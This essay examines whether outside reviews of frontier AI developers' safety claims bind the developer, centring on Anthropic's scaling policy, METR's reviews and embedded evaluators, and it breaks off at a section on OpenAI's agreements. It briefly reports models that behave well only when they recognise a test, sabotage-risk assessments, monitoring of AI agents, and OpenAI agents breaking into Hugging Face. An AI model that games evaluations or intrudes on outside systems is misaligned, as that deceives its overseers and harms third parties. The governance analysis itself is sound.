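# Binding and non-binding external review of frontier AI developers' safety claims

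## What is reviewed, and what it means for a review to bind

In an external review, people outside an AI developer examine its claims about the safety of its systems and reach a finding. The finding is binding if the developer has a legal duty to follow it and someone else can enforce that duty, and advisory if the developer may lawfully ignore it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains frontier systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. It counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available.

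### Three kinds of safety claim

Most of what reviewers check comes from two kinds of document. A safety policy describes the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it plans to do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) a "voluntary framework". In periodic risk reports, the developer sets out the risks of its current models, its safeguards, and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months.

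A capability claim concerns what a model can do. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for automated AI research, and one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. If effective scale ordinarily grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth, because two years of progress happen in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic stated in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, partly disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning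 threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. A reviewer who found "the threshold claim" wrong would therefore have to specify which statement they meant.

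A safeguard claim concerns the measures meant to keep a model's capabilities from causing harm, such as filters, monitoring, access controls and security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes one in its section on misalignment (models acting on goals their makers did not intend), where the fifth of eight numbered claims is that catastrophic harm from certain forms of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". A safeguard claim can be wrong even when the developer has described the model perfectly. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published on ai.rud.is, interprets this as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's position on chemical and biological weapons.

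A compliance claim is a claim that a company has followed its own policy. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic made a more flattering claim in October 2026, when it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met, ahead of schedule, a published goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined.

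In both examples the company assessed its own work, which is the usual argument for external review. Compliance claims are the easiest to check, since anyone with the records can establish that an evaluation was run three days late. They are probably also the least informative about danger, because a company can comply fully with a policy that is too weak, or breach a strict one without causing harm.

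### Testing, reviewing and auditing

A reviewer can test the model by running it, measuring what it can do and trying to break its safeguards. Or the reviewer can largely accept the developer's evidence and ask whether the conclusion follows. METR (2026) did the latter with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which might be weaker than they looked if the model could recognise that it was being tested.

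An audit also covers the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They argue for auditing companies as well as testing models because risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm without being released. Even flawless test results for a released model would give no information about a more capable model that the company runs only internally, or about who can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that moved some way in this direction, on the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

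The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws a different line. In Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a confirmatory assessment stays within the developer's framework and asks whether the developer carried out its own assessment properly and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment the outsiders bring methods of their own choosing and see whether the safety conclusion survives them. (The Forum adds a third function, supplementation, in which outsiders lend expertise or extra hands. This has less to do with evaluating claims.)

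This distinction differs from the one between testing and reasoning. Rerunning the developer's own tests involves testing the model, but it is confirmatory. It may expose a scoring error, but it won't reveal that a biology quiz measures textbook knowledge when the concern is weapons. A review of methodology can catch the bad quiz but, as the Forum concedes, will miss errors that emerge only when someone runs the test. What the Forum calls a holistic review examines the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to deploy. The Forum acknowledges that the documents in such a review describe safeguards as their designers intended them, which may not be how they work under stress. The Forum's scheme does not cover compliance with regulation. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of compliance with its own procedures, but that review does not extend to "substantive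 outcomes".

Robustness and confirmatory assessments tend to lead to different disputes. In a robustness assessment, the reviewer may get the model to do something the developer said it could not do, which directly contradicts the developer's claim. A confirmatory assessment more often ends with the reviewer concluding that the developer has not shown its claim to be true. The developer can then provide more evidence, narrow the claim, or reply that the reviewer is asking for too much.

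### Four questions about binding force

People tend to use "binding" as a yes-or-no word. It is more useful to ask four things about any finding.

- Who must obey it? Perhaps only the developer, perhaps also whoever asked for the review, such as a customer or a regulator.
- On which question? A finding might settle whether the developer ran a test correctly, whether the evidence supports a claim, how large a risk is, or whether the company may release the model. These are very different powers.
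- Who can enforce it? A party to a contract can sue. A public authority can fine or issue an order. If nobody can do either, the duty exists on paper only.
- Who can reopen it? A court might hear a challenge on narrow grounds, or an appeal body might look at everything afresh. If the losing side can simply commission a second reviewer and start again, the finding was advice.

The second question is the easiest to overlook. A tribunal's ruling on whether a developer ran a test as documented could be fully binding even if the tribunal had no authority over the launch.

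### A disputed rating, two weeks before release

A hypothetical case makes the degrees of binding force easier to compare. A developer plans to release a model in two weeks, and its risk report calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model "very low". (Anthropic used this wording for misalignment risk until August 2026, when, as ai.rud.is noted, it moved to "low".) An outside reviewer reads the full report and finds the evidence inadequate, because the developer's tests cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

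The reviewer has found that the evidence does not support the developer's claim that the risk is very low, though it has not found that the risk is high. The developer thinks the reviewer is wrong and wants to keep its planned date.

If the finding is advisory, the developer can release on schedule, keep the words "very low", and give no reply. It has no legal duty to follow the finding, so there is nothing to enforce and no need to reopen anything. It may still choose to delay, and may have good reasons to.

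Under a duty to respond, the developer must answer in public, either by withdrawing the rating or by defending it with reasons. It can still release the model on the planned day. Others can enforce only that the developer answers, so a thin paragraph might be enough unless the rule also sets a standard for the reasons. Deadlines also matter a great deal. Anthropic's policy, for instance, asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days. If a developer had 30 days to reply to a finding, it could release the model in the case and answer two weeks later.

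The next degree is a finding that binds only one of two parties. Suppose a large customer has a contract under which it will take the model only if the "very low" rating passes review. If only the developer has agreed to be bound, it must accept the adverse finding and cannot make the customer take the model. If the reviewer had upheld the rating, the customer could still have rejected that finding and taken the dispute to court. Only the customer can enforce the term, and the contract does not stop the developer from releasing the model to everyone else in two weeks.

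When the finding binds both sides, the customer gives up that freedom, and neither side can seek a more sympathetic reviewer. The adverse finding has the same effect as before, but if it had been favourable, the customer would have had to accept the rating as adequately supported unless it could show, say, fraud. A developer might well prefer this to being bound alone, since it gets finality in exchange for the risk of losing.

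Finally, the law might make a favourable finding a condition of general release. The developer then cannot release the model until the reviewer approves, whereas in the other four arrangements the release goes ahead unless the developer holds back or a separate rule stops it. The reviewer does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, because a finding of "inadequate" or an unfinished review is enough to stop the launch. If that happens, the developer misses its date and must produce better evidence, change the model or its safeguards, or use whatever appeal the law provides.

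Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to this. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block commercial releases, and even internal training or deployment, where they judge the risks unacceptable. A power to block differs from a condition of release when the regulator is slow to decide. With a power to block, the regulator in the invented case would have two weeks to act, after which the developer could release the model, whereas a condition of release would hold the model back until the regulator approved it.

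The five degrees rank only legal force, so a finding that binds both parties on a minor technical point may have less effect than a duty to respond that requires a company to defend its central claim in public.

### Independence, access and publicity

The quality of a review does not make it binding either. A reviewer can be independent, in the sense of having no reason to please the developer, have deep access to internal evidence, and publish everything it finds, but none of this gives anyone a duty to obey it.

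METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 combined these properties differently. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and it was published in full. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw far more, including extensive non-public data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that METR had reached its conclusions with complete independence, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder for others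 to check. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, however much a reviewer has seen or published.

Rigour does not make an audit binding either. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the top level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible. A company could undergo an audit at this level and still be free to disregard its conclusions. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period, likewise gain access through their position but no power to give the developer orders.

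A review can also be binding without being open or thorough. A private tribunal can decide a dispute in secret, on little evidence, and the parties must still comply if they agreed beforehand to accept the result.

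## Who decides after a voluntary review

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a risk report. Colleagues criticise it, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two of them make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

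After the two officers approve a report, they send it, with their decision, to the company's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic that exists to appoint some of its directors. Anthropic sends the report out for full external review within a week of that handover and asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it, so their formal comments will normally arrive after the officers have decided. The officers receive "any available external feedback", but they don't have to wait for more. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later, but the chief executive could still have approved the report before the review was complete.

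Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a regular schedule, not with each model release. If it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes its own analysis of the model's risks. The policy doesn't require external review of that analysis, so the model could launch before any outside reviewer has read it.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic promises to "work toward a practice" of comprehensive public reviews, which it calls an experiment. It firmly commits to completing a review with at least one outside party only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

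A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic itself concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The policy gives many more people a say in whether a report counts as significantly redacted, which means that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make this judgement, apparently without the others' agreement. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version omits too much.

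Asking for both conditions makes some sense. If the public can see all the important evidence, anyone can review it, and a reviewer with special access adds less. But perhaps no one competent will spend weeks reviewing it unless asked.

It is uncertain what triggers the duty to seek a review. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, but it did not think that its newest released model had done so, an assessment it called "uncertain", as Zinner reports. The duty depends on a risk report covering *a model* that crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a highly capable model, and would not have to seek a review. It seems more natural to expect a company in that position to have its next redacted report reviewed. A summary table in the policy lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for this threshold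 without mentioning redactions, although, according to a footnote, the table should not be read as a source of separate plans. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation", settles such questions.

The Trust provides a second route to a compulsory review. Since April 2026 it has been able to request one, public or private, of a whole risk report or particular sections, and Anthropic has committed to carrying it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time. METR did review that report's section on automated research, but at Anthropic's invitation. When reviews are by invitation, the company can choose which sections are reviewed or decide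 not to invite a review at all.

### What Anthropic asks its reviewers

Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice.

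The reviewer then addresses four questions:

- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim, and if so, why?
- What would reduce the risks further?

Anthropic also asks whether its redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements. It does not ask whether to release a model. A reviewer could recommend delay in answer to the fourth question, but this would have the same status as the reviewer's other recommendations.

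The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to respond to a reviewer or say which objections it accepts. It must, however, tell the board and the Trust what the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and each new risk report must explain changes in safeguards since the last one. Anthropic hopes reviewers' judgements will "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public as well as our employees", so a reviewer's influence depends on other people reading the review.

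### The board and the Trust

A developer may argue that its own systems add relatively little danger, given what other companies are doing anyway. If this argument, called a marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, two signatures are not enough, and the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. A veto is sensible here because every developer can make the same argument at once, and each can use it to justify a level of risk that none would defend on its own.

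| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a risk report and the plans based on it | Decide | Learns of the decision afterwards | Learns of the decision afterwards |
| Accept a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Order a review that the policy doesn't otherwise require | May arrange one | No stated power | Can require one |
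| Choose the reviewer | Anthropic selects | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Change the policy | Propose | Approves | Gives advice |

The reviewer takes part in none of these decisions, so the table has no column for reviewers. Ordinarily, the Trust can get a risk report reviewed and reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but it cannot use the review to reverse the decision. The board presumably can reverse it, since a board normally has authority over a chief executive, but the policy doesn't call for the board to reconsider after a critical review.

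The Trust also cannot block an amendment to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect, but does not have to give advance notice. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

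Some of these changes strengthened review. The 29 April version gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve reviewers, and the July version required Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, each redaction in a public report. Other changes altered the standards a reviewer would apply. The July version specified that the research threshold would not be crossed if AI progress was constant or slowing overall, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which isn't happening if progress is merely holding steady. That is reasonable, but crossing this threshold also makes external review compulsory, so the clarification narrowed the cases in which Anthropic must seek a review.

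The Next Web reports that the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed, from AI that could "significantly help" the people concerned to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic accepted that its models might give such people significant uplift but stated that they did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who found significant uplift would have had a strong case that the models met the old threshold, but the same finding is compatible with Anthropic's claims under the new one.

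Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust", since Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He is roughly right about the policy's legal force, but he gives little credit to the published change log, which lets anyone see that the policy has changed and ask why.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR had begun reviewing Anthropic's reports before most of these rules existed. In a pilot report written in the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), and states that it made further edits in response to the reviews it received (Anthropic, 2025). METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's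 answers on good faith, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR wrote one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised version it received on 3 March. It expected the public report to eventually resemble the revised version.

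METR's May 2026 review is a harder test of the process, because this time METR rejected the argument. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reconstructs the argument, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then inferred that other fields were also safe for now, because the danger would appear early in AI research.

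The first step relied mostly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

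This is a serious flaw. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen people who thought it was one in a thousand, and only the second group would have supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had several other objections to the survey:

- Its title and opening lines told staff that it would help to decide whether the model called for a higher safety level, and the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
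- Five people at first gave an answer other than the most sceptical one. Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the others. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- In its own randomised trials on software developers, METR had found people to be poor judges of how AI affects their work.

One of the five never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic still wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, which in effect counted a missing response as a no. METR proposed the more accurate wording that one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

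METR also disputed the conclusion about risk that Anthropic drew from the survey. AI that ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results could speed up AI progress enormously even if humans still chose the research direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. And if AI research was supposed to give early warning for fields such as biology, Anthropic needed to argue for this, preferably with evidence comparing the fields.

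METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of the model and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

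That combination is coherent, but it makes it hard to judge whether Anthropic was right to go ahead. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR existed only because the model was already in public use, so nobody had it in February, and a reviewer working before the release could not have used it. METR says that without this evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and, if the answers had not satisfied it, classed some of its objections as critical. It reserves that grade for flaws severe enough to make it reject the main conclusion. The review also did not extend beyond Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

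The timing would have been difficult anyway. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its final text on 27 April. The review took 52 days, compared with the 30 the policy now asks for, and covered one section of one report.

### The original review and the updated one

METR again wrote two versions of its review. The original assesses the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version assumes two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would clarify that one respondent had never directly given the answer attributed to the whole group, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in tools that staff had considered.

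As a result, METR dropped two objections, one it had classed as significant and one as minor. It also changed its rating for the adequacy of Anthropic's information from a significant issue to sufficient. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the inference from "no full automation" to "low risk", and it still judged the evidence inadequate. METR recommended that people read the original.

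The updated review shows what METR expected Anthropic to change, not what Anthropic then published. METR committed to writing another update if the revised report differed from what it expected in ways that affected its opinions. Even if Anthropic made both corrections as expected, they changed only the description of the survey, which remained just as weak as evidence. Adding a word was easy, whereas a better survey would have required asking more people new questions and might have produced a less convenient result.

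Anthropic could also have prevented METR from publishing at all, under the terms of the pilot, though it neither did so nor redacted anything.

### The dispute over the research threshold

By November the disagreement had shifted from the evidence to the threshold itself. In its August report, Anthropic accepted that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's reviewers estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez, they attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The threshold requires a doubling, so METR's best guess was right at the threshold, and its range extended well to either side. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues'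 report as showing that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

Under the policy, though, METR's reading of the threshold doesn't count as a determination. External review of the whole report would have been compulsory if Anthropic had itself concluded in August that its July models crossed the threshold, as METR later found plausible, and had judged the public report significantly redacted. METR instead worked by invitation. The announcement of 10 November brought Anthropic's and METR's positions closer but did not resolve their disagreement about the July models, because Anthropic did not base the announcement on existing models.

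The company also decides when to pause. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. No reviewer had the power to order this. Anthropic had already stated in its policy that it might pause even when its rules did not require it to, and those rules give reviewers no say in when such a pause ends.

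### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 versions of the equivalent policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave the decision to the company, but they provide for less outside review of its reasoning.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI commits to having third parties test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it considers that a deployment warrants this and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, which it treats as one input among several. Compared with Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's has a clearer route for outside advice to reach the decision-makers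 before a launch, but it sets no fixed condition under which such advice is required and does not commit the company to a public review of the whole argument.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company may make it generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The strongest arrangement in the hypothetical case of the disputed rating also makes approval a condition of release, but here the body is internal and the company imposed the condition on itself. The 2025 text does not make outside review part of that approval.

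Both companies nevertheless took part in METR's pilot exercise in early 2026. A developer may therefore accept more scrutiny than its policy requires and decline it the next time.

### Checking whether a company followed its own rules

A third-party compliance review checks whether a developer followed its own safety policy, not whether its model is dangerous. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) argue that such reviews could make companies more likely to keep to their policies and give outsiders some assurance that they had. The drawbacks they list include security risks from giving outsiders access, the expense, and damage to the company's reputation. They leave open how far the findings should guide decisions on development and deployment, and set out options that range from minimal to comprehensive.

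The roughly annual review that Anthropic has promised is of this kind, and covers only its "main procedural commitments". With the right records, a reviewer could check most of these in an afternoon, including whether the risk report came out within six months of the last one, whether the Trust approved the external reviewers, and whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted text. Two competent reviewers should reach the same yes-or-no answer on each.

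Judging a risk is harder because there is usually no record that settles it. If a catastrophe never happens, that doesn't prove its probability was one in a million rather than one in fifty. METR and Anthropic had much of the same information about Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but they still disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown this.

The February report illustrates what a procedural check would miss. If Anthropic had followed every step, so that specialists assessed the risk, colleagues criticised the draft, the right people approved it, and the report appeared on time, a compliance reviewer would have passed it. The reviewer would also have passed the survey, which could not distinguish a 40% chance from a negligible one, because no procedural rule specifies how finely a survey must distinguish probabilities. The two corrections METR expected both concerned points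 that someone could check against the survey form and the answers, but a review of procedure would probably not have covered even these.

A compliance reviewer would find little to test in some of the policy's wording. Anthropic will "aim to minimize" redactions, "strive" not to lower its published goals merely because it can't reach them, and "work toward" comprehensive external review. A company could fall far short of all three and still sincerely say it had tried. When the meaning of a firm commitment is disputed, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets it, so the reviewer may have to decide whether to measure Anthropic against the text or the officer's reading. The policy doesn't specify which to use, or commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

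## What reviewers may see and publish

Publication terms matter most when a reviewer's findings are advisory. An advisory finding can influence a developer only through people whose opinion the developer cares about, such as customers, investors, employees, legislators or its own directors, and they have to be able to read it. If the developer can keep the finding private, it can ignore it without consequence. A regulator that can block a release, however, can act on a report that nobody else has read.

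A reviewer may also be free to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it, or results for one model but not for another. It matters a lot whether the reviewer can at least disclose that something is missing. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, piloted a review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two nonprofits gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of a summary published on those terms can't tell a mild report from a harsh one with its harshest parts removed. The nonprofits said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

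### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called on AI companies to "slow the pace" at which they improve their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He also proposed bringing outside evaluators directly into the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for OpenAI on the day the essay appeared. Two months earlier, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

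Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing that no court can enforce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is much weaker than Altman's promise of "employee-like access", which implies that the auditor can look around the company. A company could fulfill the accord's promise by letting one auditor examine one set of controls.

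Between the pledges and the accord, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that set out what they thought credible embedding would require:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and never make a payment depend on what they find.
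- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them reveal where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the board without a filter. Any redaction process has a time limit and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
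- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even after reaching them.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People who work at the AI research nonprofit Transluce, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and METR also signed in a personal capacity. They have a professional interest in wider access for evaluators, although the first condition would limit whom their employers could do business with.

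The third condition is looser than it first appears, because "intellectual property" covers a great deal at an AI company, including some of what a reviewer needs to show. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, this overlap was a key sticking point in negotiations between evaluators and developers. Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets.

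### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had become more flexible by 15 October, when it announced its first embedded evaluators and a three-tier scheme. First-tier evaluators investigate narrowly defined questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. For readers of the reports, the biggest change is therefore between the first and second tiers, where Anthropic gives up the power to keep a report private.

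METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the detailed design of the models). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices.

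SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. That chapter contains the rewritten threshold, and Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing its assessment. CNA reports that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio broader access and publication rights after the review. This is awkward because SecureBio may have to criticise a company that will then decide whether to offer it better terms. In Anthropic's favour, SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report.

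The third partner is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Its planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as their makers intend. Anthropic said that its partners other than METR had more limited access and publication rights. This suggests that Faculty is in the first tier, though CNA names a tier only for METR and SecureBio.

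Faculty also has a conflict of interest. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a multi-year partnership to form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture professionals on Claude. Accenture thus has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. The partnership almost certainly counts as "other significant commercial business", which the Forum's first condition rules out.

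One could defend the choice of Faculty by saying that it is mostly there to test models. A contractor who breaks a safeguard before launch is useful to Anthropic whoever owns the contractor, and Anthropic's own policy applies its ban on financial interests to reviewers of its risk reports. But that defence treats Faculty as additional staff for the company, so a favourable result from Faculty shouldn't count for much as outside confirmation.

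METR has far weaker ties to AI companies. It relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although KSL notes that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. An evaluator that needs access still has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer that grants it, and developers choose their evaluators.

Numbers may be a more immediate problem. Anthropic compares its scheme to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, one of several specialists who comment in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, turned the comparison against the company. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, he pointed out, and six people with employee-level access also face an employee-level volume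 of documents. Researchers had already met this difficulty at OpenAI. Two METR staff and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Bank examiners can also call on a regulator with legal powers, which METR can't.)

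### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has its own terms.

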